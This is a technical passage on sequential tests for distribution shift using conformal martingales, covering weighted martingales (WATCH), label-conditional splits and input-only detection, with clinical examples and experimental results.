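But a covariate shift can also make predictions easier. If the share of older patients falls from 20% to 5%, the ±10 mmHg intervals cover 94% of patients instead of 90%, which also changes the score distribution. Even after a harmful shift, the clinic may be able to adapt without retraining. When 60% of patients are older, widening the intervals to ±14 mmHg restores 90% coverage overall, although the wider intervals still cover only about 84% of older patients. An alarm that automatically starts an expensive retraining would then be a nuisance.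 It could also hide a later concept shift, because the evidence would already be far above the alarm level.

Sensitivity to covariate shift is an advantage if an alarm only prompts someone to look at the data. If an alarm takes the model out of service, the clinic may prefer a test that ignores any change the clinic can correct by reweighting.

### Weighted conformal martingales

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, developed such a test, the weighted conformal martingale. It gives more weight to reference patients who resemble the new population. For a known density ratio $w$, the weighted p-value of the newest patient is

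$$p_n = \sum_{i=1}^n \tilde w_i \big[\mathbf{1}\{\alpha_i > \alpha_n\} + \theta_n \mathbf{1}\{\alpha_i = \alpha_n\}\big], \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(x_j)},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Recall the five patients with scores of 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.40, whose last p-value was 0.32 with $\theta_5 = 0.3$. Suppose that the second, third and fifth are older, and that only the fifth arrived after the share of older patients rose from 20% to 60%. The density ratio is then $0.6/0.2 = 3$ for older patients and $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ for younger ones, and the five ratios add up to 10. The weighted p-value is

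$$p_5 = \frac{3 + 0.3 \times (3 + 3)}{10} = 0.48.$$

The fifth patient's score looks less unusual because the comparison now depends mostly on other older patients.

Each patient's weight is the probability that this patient was the newest, given the five records but not their order. So $p_5$ is uniform if the relation between inputs and labels, $P(Y \mid X)$, has not changed and the inputs have shifted exactly as the ratio $w$ describes. A weighted martingale tests both conditions at once, so an alarm may mean a concept shift or a wrong ratio.

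The false-alarm bound also requires successive p-values to be independent. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that this followed for any data distribution once the weights were correct. Prinster and colleagues corrected the claim after using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review their theory. In their counterexample, the first two of three coin tosses are fair, and the third is fair if they agree but copies the second if they differ. All three p-values are uniform, but when the second is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who waits for this case and then bets on small p-values gains 8.3% on average. The corrected theorem requires that each observation not depend on the order of the values before it, though it may depend on which values they were. The covariate-shift hypothesis satisfies this requirement because it assumes independent observations.

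In practice, nobody tells the clinic the ratio or the time of the shift. The monitoring system WATCH therefore works in stages:

1. It starts as an ordinary conformal martingale with equal weights.
2. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, runs alongside it.
3. When the input-only martingale passes a set level, WATCH uses a classifier to estimate the density ratio of the inputs, and updates this estimate as patients arrive.
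4. From then on, it ranks each new patient against a frozen reference set, using the estimated weights.

Freezing the reference set keeps the calculation manageable. With a growing set, exact weights would require considering every way of choosing which records came after the shift, and 1,000 old patients and 20 new ones give more than $10^{41}$ ways. But a frozen set makes the p-values depend on one another, as in the unweighted case. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem then applies directly only to the first p-value after adaptation begins. They suggest either drawing a fresh reference set for every patient or assuming that the existing one is large enough to match the true score distribution. With the second option, an alarm can also mean that the reference set was unrepresentative. Kuang and Xia derive exact rank probabilities, but these do not solve the problem as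 they stand because they assume that reference and new patients come from the same distribution.

Another weakness of the frozen set is that it includes patients who arrived after the shift but before its detection. If the input-only martingale takes 50 patients to detect the shift, those 50 stay in the reference set as if they belonged to the old population.

Comparing the two martingales helps to identify the cause of an alarm:

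| Input-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis in WATCH |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Covariate shift that reweighting can correct |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Low | High | Concept shift |

This diagnosis can be wrong. If the retirement home opens in the same month that the health authority changes its case definition, both martingales may rise, and WATCH would classify the alarm as an extreme covariate shift. The input-only martingale can also miss a covariate shift that leaves the distribution of its scores unchanged.

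### The WATCH experiments

Prinster and colleagues used three regression datasets: a US survey of medical spending, records of bicycle rentals, and measurements of superconductors. They used the absolute residual as the score. To simulate covariate shift, they selected some test observations more often than others. In the medical data, for example, younger and better-educated people became more common after the 500th of 3,000 test observations.

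Over 200 runs, this shift pushed the average coverage of ordinary prediction intervals above the 90% target, and the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. The weighted martingale stayed below its alarm level, and the weighted intervals became narrower and kept their coverage. The results on the other two datasets were similar. The paper calls the ordinary martingale's alarms "unnecessary", but they are not false alarms in the sense of Ville's inequality, because the data were no longer exchangeable.

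To create concept shift, Prinster and colleagues changed the labels in a way that depended on the inputs. They compared both martingales with the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which here tracked how often prediction intervals missed the true value. Each method in the table limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1% under its own assumptions. The entries are average detection delays, measured in observations.

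| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Tracking misses of weighted intervals | Tracking misses of ordinary intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 | 475.2 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 | 607.7 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 | 813.1 |

In this comparison, the weighted martingale, which tolerates covariate shift, detected concept shift about as fast as the ordinary one. Both were more than three times as fast as tracking misses. One reason is that a miss records only whether a residual exceeds a threshold, while the ranks used by the martingales also distinguish between residuals on the same side of it. The tracking method also needs a separate set of held-out data.

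The advantage was smaller when the average time to a false alarm only had to be at least 20,000 observations. With weighted intervals, the martingale-based method took 102 observations on the medical data, while the fastest version of the tracking method took 111. On the bicycle data they took 156 and 154, and on the superconductor data they took 143 and 193.

Prinster and colleagues also tested image classifiers on handwritten digits and on photographs of objects, corrupted by changes such as added brightness. The score was 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the true label. The table gives averages over ten runs and all types of corruption. For the photographs, they treated the mildest corruption, mixed with clean images, as harmless.

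| Images | Unnecessary alarms, weighted / ordinary | Missed alarms, weighted / ordinary | Delay, weighted / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 7.3 / 25.4 | 2.9 / 2.4 | 156.4 / 285.3 |
| Photographs, mildest corruption | 12.2 / 34.3 | 6.6 / 5.9 | 188.0 / 176.5 |
| Photographs, severest corruption | not reported | 0.9 / 1.2 | 129.7 / 170.3 |

The weighted martingale raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms and detected the severest corruption faster. The faster detection may be partly due to the frozen reference set, which later corrupted images cannot contaminate. These results are weaker evidence about real deployments than the regression results are, because the validation data included some corrupted images to improve the weights, and a clinic would not normally have examples of a shift before it happened.

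### Badly estimated weights

A wrong density ratio leaves part of the covariate shift uncorrected. Suppose the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, but the clinic's estimated ratio corresponds to a rise to only 40%. With the classifier that is less certain about older patients, the weighted martingale can then grow at up to 0.081 nats per patient. At that rate it would reach 100 after about 57 patients, compared with 12 for the ordinary martingale, even though the relation between symptoms and diagnoses had not changed.

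Prinster and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a simulation where no straight line could separate the old inputs from the new ones. Logistic regression estimated the ratio badly, and the weighted martingale raised an alarm. It raised none when a neural network estimated the ratio. The researchers consider the alarm appropriate because the chosen estimator could not adapt to the shift. That is reasonable if the clinic wants to know that its correction has failed. But coverage had risen in this example, so the predictions were too cautious rather than unsafe, and a better estimator would have been enough to fix them.

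*Supplement to Submission 9679 Author Response* describes further simulations prompted by reviewers' questions. In one, WATCH estimated weights from the start of deployment instead of waiting for the input-only martingale. After a mild shift, its evidence rose for longer before the weights adapted, because they had been fitted to data with no shift. But it detected an extreme covariate shift faster and performed nearly the same on concept shift.

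Other methods check the correction separately. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) tests sequentially whether proposed weights balance the inputs well enough before anyone uses them. Pournaderi compares the reweighted old scores with the scores of a small labelled sample from the new population. A large difference means that the ratio is wrong or that $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed. A small difference does not establish that the ratio is right and $P(Y \mid X)$ is unchanged, because a concept shift can leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

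### New inputs outside the old range

Weighting cannot help with patients unlike any in the reference set. If the clinic has never treated anyone over 80, no weighting of its past patients shows how large prediction errors are at that age. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states the general condition that any input that occurs after the shift must also have been possible before it.

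Without a safeguard, such patients would leave the martingale almost unable to detect anything. The estimated ratio would be very large for the new patient and close to zero for everyone else. If the new patient had 98% of the total weight, the p-value would be $0.98\,\theta_n$ plus at most 0.02, so it would depend almost entirely on the random number $\theta_n$, however large the prediction error.

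WATCH therefore changes the p-value when the new patient's own weight is at least the allowed error rate (10% for intervals with 90% coverage). The weighted prediction set then contains every possible label, so it is useless. WATCH sets $\theta_n$ to zero, so the p-value in this example is at most 0.02, and a bet of $1.5 - p$ multiplies the evidence by at least 1.48. This change deliberately makes the p-values non-uniform. A resulting alarm means that the system can no longer make informative predictions, and it can occur even if $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed and the ratio is correct.

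### Weights dominated by a few patients

Even when the old and new populations overlap, a few reference patients may carry most of the weight. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, 1,000 reference patients count as about 500 under this measure. If it rises from 1% to 50%, they count as only about 40, because roughly ten older patients carry half the total weight. The weighted p-values then depend heavily on the particular characteristics of those ten patients.

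Pournaderi compares three shifts with the same theoretical effective sample size and finds that the variance of the error in 90% coverage is about twice as large when the heaviest weights fall on high scores as when they fall on low ones. The usual $1/\sqrt{m}$ rate of improvement with $m$ reference observations holds exactly when the average of $w(X)^2$ over the old population is finite, even if individual weights have no upper limit.

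One remedy is to cap extreme weights, as *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) does at the 5th and 95th percentiles. But capping biases the weights. In the example where the share of older patients rises from 1% to 50%, their correct weight is 50. If the clinic caps it at 10, older patients make up only a sixth of the weighted reference set. With the classifier that is less certain about older patients, this mismatch alone would raise the evidence to 100 after about 16 patients.

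Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, observed extreme weights when they replayed WATCH on saved prediction errors from forecasts of electricity use, traffic, weather and transformer data. On three of the five data streams, the classifier separated old and new inputs almost perfectly, and the median effective sample size fell to between 1.0 and 1.2, compared with 16 and 57 on the other two. WATCH raised an alarm in all 180 runs, although its nominal false-alarm level of 5% allows at most 9 false alarms on average. In 141 runs, the alarm came before reweighting began, when WATCH was still an ordinary martingale.

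These alarms do not show that weighting fails under a pure covariate shift, because the errors also depended strongly on one another. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, and consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their target values. Reweighting the inputs cannot remove that dependence. Han and colleagues also chose the input features and adaptation settings, and they note that other configurations of WATCH remain untested.

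## Label shift and concept shift

A change in label frequencies is easier to correct for than a change in the inputs. A clinic, for example, can rank each patient only against others with the same diagnosis, so it doesn't have to estimate a density ratio. Vovk uses this idea to split the evidence into one part for changes in the labels and another for changes in the observations within each label.

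An ordinary conformal martingale mixes the two. Let $G(t \mid y)$ be the probability that a patient with diagnosis $y$ has a score of at most $t$. The overall score distribution is

$$G(t) = \sum_y P(Y = y)\, G(t \mid y).$$

A label shift changes the weights $P(Y = y)$, while a change in $P(X \mid Y)$ can change the terms $G(t \mid y)$, and both can have the same effect on $G$. Suppose the score is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, 20% of patients have flu, and the classifier is wrong for 20% of flu patients and 5% of the others, so 8% of all diagnoses are wrong. The error rate rises to 14% if the share of flu patients rises to 60%, or if the share stays at 20% but a new strain makes the classifier wrong for half of all flu patients. With independent patients and this score, the evidence from any bet on the p-values has the same distribution in both cases, so it can't be used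 to tell them apart. With the ideal bet and a very large reference set, the evidence reaches 100 after about 226 patients in either case.

### Ranking within each label

The label-conditional p-value counts only the patients who share the newest patient's diagnosis. Suppose there are $n_y$ of them so far, including the newest. If $k_y$ of these have a higher score than the newest patient and $e_y$ have the same score, again including the newest, then

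$$p_n = \frac{k_y + \theta_n e_y}{n_y}.$$

The five patients in the earlier example have scores of 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.40. If the second, fourth and fifth have flu, then among these three, no score exceeds the fifth patient's and two equal it, including the fifth patient's own. With $\theta_5 = 0.3$, the p-value is $0.3 \times 2/3 = 0.2$, compared with 0.32 when all five patients are included.

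If $P(X \mid Y)$ doesn't change and the patients are independent, then given the whole sequence of diagnoses, every ordering of the flu patients among themselves is equally probable, and so is every ordering of the patients with colds. Each p-value is therefore uniform and independent of the others, whatever the sequence of diagnoses. A flu epidemic makes the clinic use the flu group more often, but it doesn't change the distribution of a flu patient's rank within that group.

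*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) calls this weaker assumption the exchangeability-within-label model. It allows the labels to follow any pattern. In Vovk's example of letters from an English text, the letters are far from exchangeable, but the different handwritten versions of "a" may well be. Under this assumption, a label-conditional conformal martingale keeps its false-alarm bound, while an ordinary one could raise an alarm because of the order in which English spelling puts the letters.

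In the example with the new strain, only the p-values of flu patients change. As with the age groups in the swapped-error example, the clinic may choose its bet after learning the category. If it bets only on flu patients, it gains up to 0.045 nats per arriving patient, and the evidence reaches 100 after about 103 patients. If it uses one betting function for everyone, the best rate is 0.011 nats per arriving patient, and reaching 100 takes about 438 patients. This is slower than the ordinary martingale, so ranking within labels doesn't always speed up detection.

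### Splitting the evidence into two factors

To test the labels separately, Vovk gives every observation a score that depends only on its label and on the unordered set of data. The clinic could assign 1 to colds, 2 to flu and 3 to Covid-19. Ranking these scores among all patients, with random tie-breaking, produces a label p-value $p'_n$. The clinic now has two martingales: $S^{Y}_n$ bets on the label p-values, and $S^{X \mid Y}_n$ bets on the p-values within labels. Vovk's decomposable martingale is their product, so the log evidence is a sum:

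$$\ln S_n = \ln S^{Y}_n + \ln S^{X \mid Y}_n.$$

The product of two martingales is not generally a martingale. For example, multiplying the bet that pays 1.5 or 0.5 by a copy of itself gives a bet that pays 2.25 or 0.25, which averages 1.25. The bettor's capital would then grow by 25% per patient on average, even without any shift.

Vovk rules this out by working backwards through the stream. Suppose we know five patients' records, three with flu and two with colds, but not their order. Under exchangeability, each patient is equally likely to have come last, so the label p-value $p'_5$ is uniform. Now we learn that the last patient had flu. Each of the three flu patients is equally likely to have been that patient, so the within-label p-value $p_5$ is uniform whatever $p'_5$ was. Then we learn which patient it was. The other four are still in random order, so the same argument applies to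 $p'_4$ and $p_4$, and so on back to the first patient. All ten p-values are therefore independent and uniform. The next pair of bets has an expected return of 1 given all the earlier p-values, so the product of the bets' returns is a martingale.

The argument requires separate random numbers for breaking ties in the two rankings. It also requires within-label scores that depend only on the unordered data, because a score that used the order of earlier labels could contain information about the label p-values. Finally, it requires full exchangeability. If the labels follow a predictable pattern, the product can grow even though the guarantee for the within-label factor still holds.

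The clinic can also average the two martingales because the two sets of p-values are jointly independent, although averaging is not generally safe for martingales with different scores. Multiplying works better when both martingales grow, but if only the symptoms change, losing bets on the labels reduce the product. Averaging loses at most 0.69 nats relative to the larger martingale.

The split can increase the total evidence because it uses the label as well as the score. By the chain rule, the divergence between the old and new distributions of label and score together is

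$$D\big(P_1(Y) \,\|\, P_0(Y)\big) + \sum_y P_1(y)\, D\big(g_1(\cdot \mid y) \,\|\, g_0(\cdot \mid y)\big),$$

where $g_0(\cdot \mid y)$ and $g_1(\cdot \mid y)$ are the old and new score densities for label $y$. By the data-processing inequality, this sum is at least the divergence between the score distributions alone, which limits the ordinary martingale. The first term is the most that bets on the labels can gain per patient, and the second is the most that bets within labels can gain. Reaching the second generally requires a different bet for each label. Vovk's theorem about the product, however, covers only bets based on the p-values.

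A badly chosen bet can also miss a label shift. Suppose the three diagnoses are equally common, and then flu rises to half of all patients while colds and Covid-19 each fall to a quarter. If the label scores are 1, 2 and 3 and flu has the middle score, the average label p-value stays at 0.5. A bet of the form $1 + \varepsilon(p - 0.5)$ then gains nothing on average, although a bet with three bins could gain 0.059 nats per patient.

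### Results on handwritten digits

Vovk tested the split on the 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. The writer's intended digit causes the image, so a change in $P(X \mid Y)$ means the same digit starts to look different, perhaps because of new handwriting or a new scanner.

In the April 2021 revision of the paper, the score was the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour, ignoring the labels. Vovk tested the labels by giving each digit the median score of its images. Both factors used the Simple Jumper. The within-label factor ended at about $10^{55}$, higher than the ordinary martingale with the same score. The product exceeded $10^{93}$, so the label factor contributed roughly 38 orders of magnitude. When Vovk shuffled the digits, all the martingales quickly lost capital.

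These figures suggest that most of the evidence came from changes in the images, but the results in the first version of the paper, from December 2020, suggest that it came mostly from changes in the labels. In that version, the score compared an image's distance to the nearest image of the same digit with its distance to the nearest image of a different digit, and the betting was more cautious. The within-label factor reached only about $10^{10}$ and began to climb during the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set. The ordinary martingale exceeded $10^{18}$, and the label factor ended even higher. Vovk concluded at the time that label shift alone could explain the departure from exchangeability.

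Squaring the distance to the same digit in the score strengthened the within-label evidence over the test images and weakened the label evidence. Using only the distance to the same digit strengthened the within-label evidence and weakened the label evidence further. Multiplying the best label factor by the best within-label factor gave $5.16 \times 10^{43}$.

The data were the same throughout, so the sizes of the two factors depend partly on how well each score and bet suits its part of the shift. They therefore don't measure how much of the shift lies in the labels and how much in the images. A within-label factor of $10^{55}$ is overwhelming evidence that the images of some digits changed or followed a pattern in time, but a small factor could result from an unsuitable score.

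The first version also used the same random numbers for both factors, which violates a condition of the theorem. This probably had little effect, because a within-label p-value depends on its random number only through ties among similar images, which are rare. In the label ranking, by contrast, all images of the same digit tie. The revision used separate random numbers.

Vovk also checked the revised software on simulated streams without a shift. Across 100 million streams of 100 observations each, the ordinary, within-label and label martingales all had average final values within 0.001 of 1, although their medians were about 0.43. With 1,000 observations per stream, the medians were below 0.0005, and the averages across a million streams were only about 0.75, because so few runs reach the high values that keep the expected value at 1.

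### Two meanings of concept shift

Vovk defines concept shift as a change in $P(X \mid Y)$, following Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Their definition depends on the direction of causation. If the inputs cause the label, as a customer's behaviour determines whether a payment is fraudulent, concept shift means that $P(Y \mid X)$ changes while $P(X)$ stays the same. If the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms, concept shift means that $P(X \mid Y)$ changes while $P(Y)$ stays the same. Vovk uses the second definition without requiring $P(Y)$ to stay the same, and Eliades and Papadopoulos (2022) adopt Vovk's terms. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) instead uses "concept shift" for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ with fixed $P(X)$.

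*Deceptive Risk Minimization* points out that the two meanings agree if neither $P(X)$ nor $P(Y)$ changes. By Bayes' rule, $P(Y \mid X)$ then changes exactly when $P(X \mid Y)$ does. If $P(X)$ or $P(Y)$ changes, even the simplest shifts can fit one meaning but not the other.

A pure label shift usually changes $P(Y \mid X)$, as in the earlier example of fever. If the share of flu patients rises from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ and the symptoms of every disease stay the same, the odds of flu for a patient with any given symptoms are multiplied by

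$$\frac{\pi_1 / (1 - \pi_1)}{\pi_0 / (1 - \pi_0)}.$$

In that example, where flu rises from 10% to 30% of patients, the multiplier is about 3.9. The within-label factor doesn't react, even though the classifier's probabilities are now wrong. They would still be right if the inputs completely determined the label, a case that Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes.

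Eliades and Papadopoulos write that label shift leaves the decision boundaries unchanged, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a counterexample. Their two classes have normally distributed inputs with means of −1.5 and 1.5. When the share of the higher class rises from 50% to 80%, the best boundary moves from 0 to about −0.23 if the variance is 0.5. The false-positive and true-positive rates at any fixed boundary stay the same, because each is calculated within one class. Vovk therefore worries more about changes in $P(X \mid Y)$, which invalidate the known trade-off between the two rates. After a label shift, a clinic can keep its model and choose a new threshold.

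### Why the split is not a diagnosis

A covariate shift can also raise the within-label factor. Suppose $X = 1$ for patients who live with someone who has flu, and $Y = 1$ for patients who have it themselves. Among exposed patients 90% have flu, and among the others 20% do. A health campaign then encourages exposed people to visit the clinic, and their share rises from 50% to 80%. This is a pure covariate shift, since $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. But the share of flu patients who were exposed rises from

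$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.95,$$

and the share of patients without flu who were exposed rises from 11% to 33%. With 1 minus the correct probability of the true diagnosis as the score, the within-label factor can grow by 0.098 nats per patient and reach 100 after about 47 patients. Someone who took this for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ might retrain a classifier whose probabilities were still correct.

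The overlap between labels makes this unavoidable. If $w(x)$ is the new density of inputs divided by the old one, a covariate shift multiplies the density of inputs with label $y$ by

$$\frac{w(x)}{\mathbb{E}_0[w(X) \mid Y = y]}.$$

The distribution of inputs within a label stays the same only if $w$ is constant over all inputs that can have that label. If every input can have every label, this condition holds only when there is no covariate shift.

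If its inputs take only a few values, the clinic can reverse the split, testing the inputs with one martingale and the labels given the inputs with another. The second martingale ranks each patient only against those with the same input, using a score that depends on the label. The table compares the campaign with two other changes. In one, flu rises from 55% to 76% of patients, as it does during the campaign, but $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. In the other, a new case definition lowers the share of exposed patients diagnosed with flu from 90% to 60%, but the distribution of inputs stays the same. Each entry is the best growth rate, in nats per patient, with very large reference sets and a separate bet for each category.

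| What the martingale tests | More exposed patients | More flu | New case definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Inputs within each label | 0.098 | 0 | 0.110 |
| Inputs | 0.193 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Labels within each input | 0 | 0.050 | 0.156 |

Vovk's split, in the top two rows, separates the rise in flu from the other two changes. It doesn't separate the campaign from the new case definition, because each makes both factors grow. The reversed split separates these two, because the new definition changes the distribution of labels for a given input and the campaign doesn't. But it can't distinguish an ordinary rise in flu from a change in both the inputs and the case definition.

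Running both splits therefore narrows down the cause, provided the martingales have suitable scores, good bets and enough data. Identifying the shift depends partly on one factor staying low, which does not prove that nothing changed. If a campaign and a new strain arrive together, all four martingales may grow. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* avoids the problem by assuming that $P(X \mid Y)$ is fixed, so any change in the inputs must come from the labels. The within-label factor can show that this assumption is false but cannot confirm it.

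### Categories based on inputs or groups

The reversed split is valid because Vovk's proofs don't require the categories to be labels. Any function of the observation that takes finitely many values, such as the patient's sex, can define them. Martingales that use such categories are called Mondrian, after the painter, because the underlying model divides the data into non-overlapping rectangles and requires exchangeability only within each one.

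A Mondrian conformal martingale does not respond to changes in how common its categories are, so the clinic can define the categories according to which changes it wants to ignore. If each branch of the clinic is a category, for example, the martingale will not raise an alarm just because one branch grows faster than another.

Ranking examples within broad categories only partly corrects for a covariate shift, because the mix of examples within a category can still change. Suppose the clinic ranks patients over 65 against one another, and the classifier is wrong for 5% of those under 75 and 15% of those 75 and over. If the share of patients 75 and over in this group rises from 20% to 60%, the group's error rate rises from 7% to 11%, and the martingale can grow even though $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed.

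Narrower age bands reduce this problem but do not remove it when age is continuous. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, study tests that compare continuous data from two periods. They prove that if such a test has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm whenever $P(Y \mid X)$ is unchanged, whatever the distributions, then it has at most a 1% chance of detecting any change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

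No two patients have exactly the same continuous input, so a single rule that varied sharply enough between nearly identical patients could have produced the outcomes in both periods, however different they look. A useful test must therefore make further assumptions. Lee and colleagues develop one approach that uses existing tests of conditional independence, along with their assumptions, and another that relies on a good estimate of the density ratio, as the weighted martingales of Prinster and colleagues do.

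### Continuous, new and rare labels

Continuous labels cause the same difficulty for Vovk's original split. If the label is a blood pressure measured precisely enough, no earlier patient has the same one, so each patient is alone in their category and the p-value is just the random number $\theta_n$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the general result that, without assumptions, no valid test of conditional independence does better than chance when the variable it conditions on is continuous, though tests that permute observations within groups work when it is discrete.

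The clinic can divide blood pressure into ranges, but it must then assume that patients within a range are similar enough. If one category covered everything above 140 mmHg and pressures above 180 became more common within it, symptoms in that category could change even though patients at each pressure still had the same symptoms. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) discusses smoothness assumptions for this purpose, which limit how quickly the distribution can change between nearby values.

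A new diagnosis creates a similar gap. The first patient with it has no earlier patient to be compared with, so the within-label p-value carries no information, and later patients with the diagnosis are compared only with one another. If they all come from one distribution, the within-label factor will never detect their arrival, but the label factor can, especially if it gives rarer labels higher scores. With such scores, the first patient with a new diagnosis after 1,000 patients with familiar ones has a label p-value below 0.001, and the power bet with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ multiplies the evidence by more than 15.

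Rare diagnoses have only a few earlier cases. Suppose that scores follow N(0,1) for every diagnosis, that 2% of patients have Covid-19, and that a new strain raises their average score by 1. With a very large reference set, a bettor who bets only on Covid-19 patients gains 0.5 nats from each. The evidence reaches 100 after about 9 of these patients, which takes about 460 arrivals. An ordinary martingale, or a label-conditional one with a single betting function for all diagnoses, would need about 14,000 arrivals because the other 98% of patients dilute the change.

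The clinic can run one martingale per diagnosis and average them, so it doesn't need to guess which disease will change. The average is valid here because the p-values are independent and uniform given all the labels. With three diagnoses, the log of the average is at most 1.1 nats below the log of the largest martingale, which raises the number of arrivals needed from 460 to about 570. The martingale that grows also shows which disease to investigate.

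These figures get worse when the reference set is small. If 1,000 reference patients include 20 with Covid-19, and the clinic also splits them by age, it may have only four older patients with the disease. As calculated earlier, the first new patient then adds at most 0.29 nats on average instead of 0.5. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that, without random tie-breaking, a p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference scores. Here that limit is 0.2. Random tie-breaking permits smaller values but adds no information about the patient.

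A growing reference set loses its old cases quickly if a rare label becomes common at the same time as its symptoms change. If the first 1,000 patients include 10 with Covid-19, and a new strain then accounts for 30% of arrivals, new cases make up half of the Covid-19 reference set after only about 33 arrivals. A fixed set avoids this contamination but needs the corrections for repeated use described earlier. (The "conditional" martingales of Liu and colleagues address that problem. They condition on a fixed reference set, not on labels.)

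Combining rare diagnoses into one category provides more reference patients, but a change in the mix of diseases within that category can then look like a change in symptoms.

### Concept shifts that escape within-label ranking

Hallberg Szabadváry's condition for invisibility applies separately to each label. With a fixed score and independent patients, the within-label p-values stay uniform if the score distribution within each label stays the same, however much $P(X \mid Y)$ changes. Reweighting a visible shift as described earlier, but separately for each label, produces such shifts. If the label frequencies also stay the same and the label scores are fixed in advance, neither factor can detect these shifts.

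A harmful shift can leave the distribution of the clinic's usual score, 1 minus the probability of the true diagnosis, unchanged. Suppose the classifier gives flu a probability of 0.2 for 10% of flu patients. For nine tenths of these patients it gives colds a probability of 0.7, and for the rest it gives Covid-19 a probability of 0.7. A new strain then reverses the proportions, so most of the misdiagnosed patients appear to have Covid-19 and may have to isolate unnecessarily. Flu still gets a probability of 0.2 for these patients, so the score has the same distribution as before. Prediction sets also keep their coverage for every diagnosis, even though the mistakes have become more harmful.

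If the clinic instead scored flu patients by the probability given to Covid-19, the evidence could grow by 0.18 nats per flu patient and reach 100 after about 26 of them. But this score would miss other changes. Hallberg Szabadváry speculates that a set of likelihood-ratio scores, each designed for a particular shift, may protect against the most important shifts.

A label-conditional conformal martingale can also be used to hide a concept shift rather than detect it. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* trains a neural network to predict the labels while penalizing growth in this martingale, to find features that are stable within each label.

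One experiment trained a network to classify coloured digits as low or high. The colour matched the label for 90% of images in the first half of the training data and 60% in the second half, but only 10% in the test data. With ordinary training, the network relied on colour, and its accuracy fell sharply on the test data. With the penalty, it performed about as well as a network trained by invariant risk minimization, which used information about when the change occurred. In a simpler experiment, a misleading feature became gradually less reliable during training, then indicated the wrong label 90% of the time in testing. The penalized network nearly matched the 75% accuracy possible from the stable feature alone.

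The approach depends on training data that vary in the relevant way. If the colours had never changed during training, there would have been no shift for the martingale to detect, and the penalty would not have led the network to ignore them.

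## Testing inputs when labels arrive late or never

Splitting the evidence by label or by input requires every patient's diagnosis. A laboratory may take days to supply one, and many deployed systems never receive labels. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls the need for labels at the moment of detection a major restriction of many established methods. The clinic can still run a conformal martingale on the inputs alone, such as symptoms, scans or sensor readings. This martingale can react at once when different patients arrive, but it can't detect every change in how symptoms relate to diagnoses.

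### What the inputs cannot reveal

An input-only test decides whether to raise an alarm from the inputs $X_1, X_2, \dots$ and perhaps some random numbers of its own. Suppose that a concept shift changes $P(Y \mid X)$ but leaves the joint distribution of the whole input sequence as it was. The test's output then has the same distribution with and without the shift, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{alarm} \mid \text{concept shift}) = \mathbb{P}(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no shift}).$$

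If the test has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, it has at most a 1% chance of detecting the shift, however many patients arrive. The argument applies to any statistic or neural network, not just conformal martingales. It also applies to tests trained on labelled data from before the shift, because the shift affects only labels that the test never receives. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) credits the point to a 2010 paper by Žliobaitė.

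The argument holds only if the whole sequence of inputs keeps its distribution, including any dependence between patients. A new strain could make patients with the same symptoms arrive in clusters without making any symptom more or less common. A martingale whose bets depend on earlier p-values might then grow.

Predicted labels, confidence and entropy can't detect a shift that changes only $P(Y \mid X)$, because a classifier computes them from the inputs. When the health authority redefines flu, the clinic's classifier still gives the same probabilities to the same symptoms, so its average confidence stays the same while its accuracy falls. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested several such substitutes for accuracy in two domains. When only $P(Y \mid X)$ changed, all of them showed exactly zero change in every time window.

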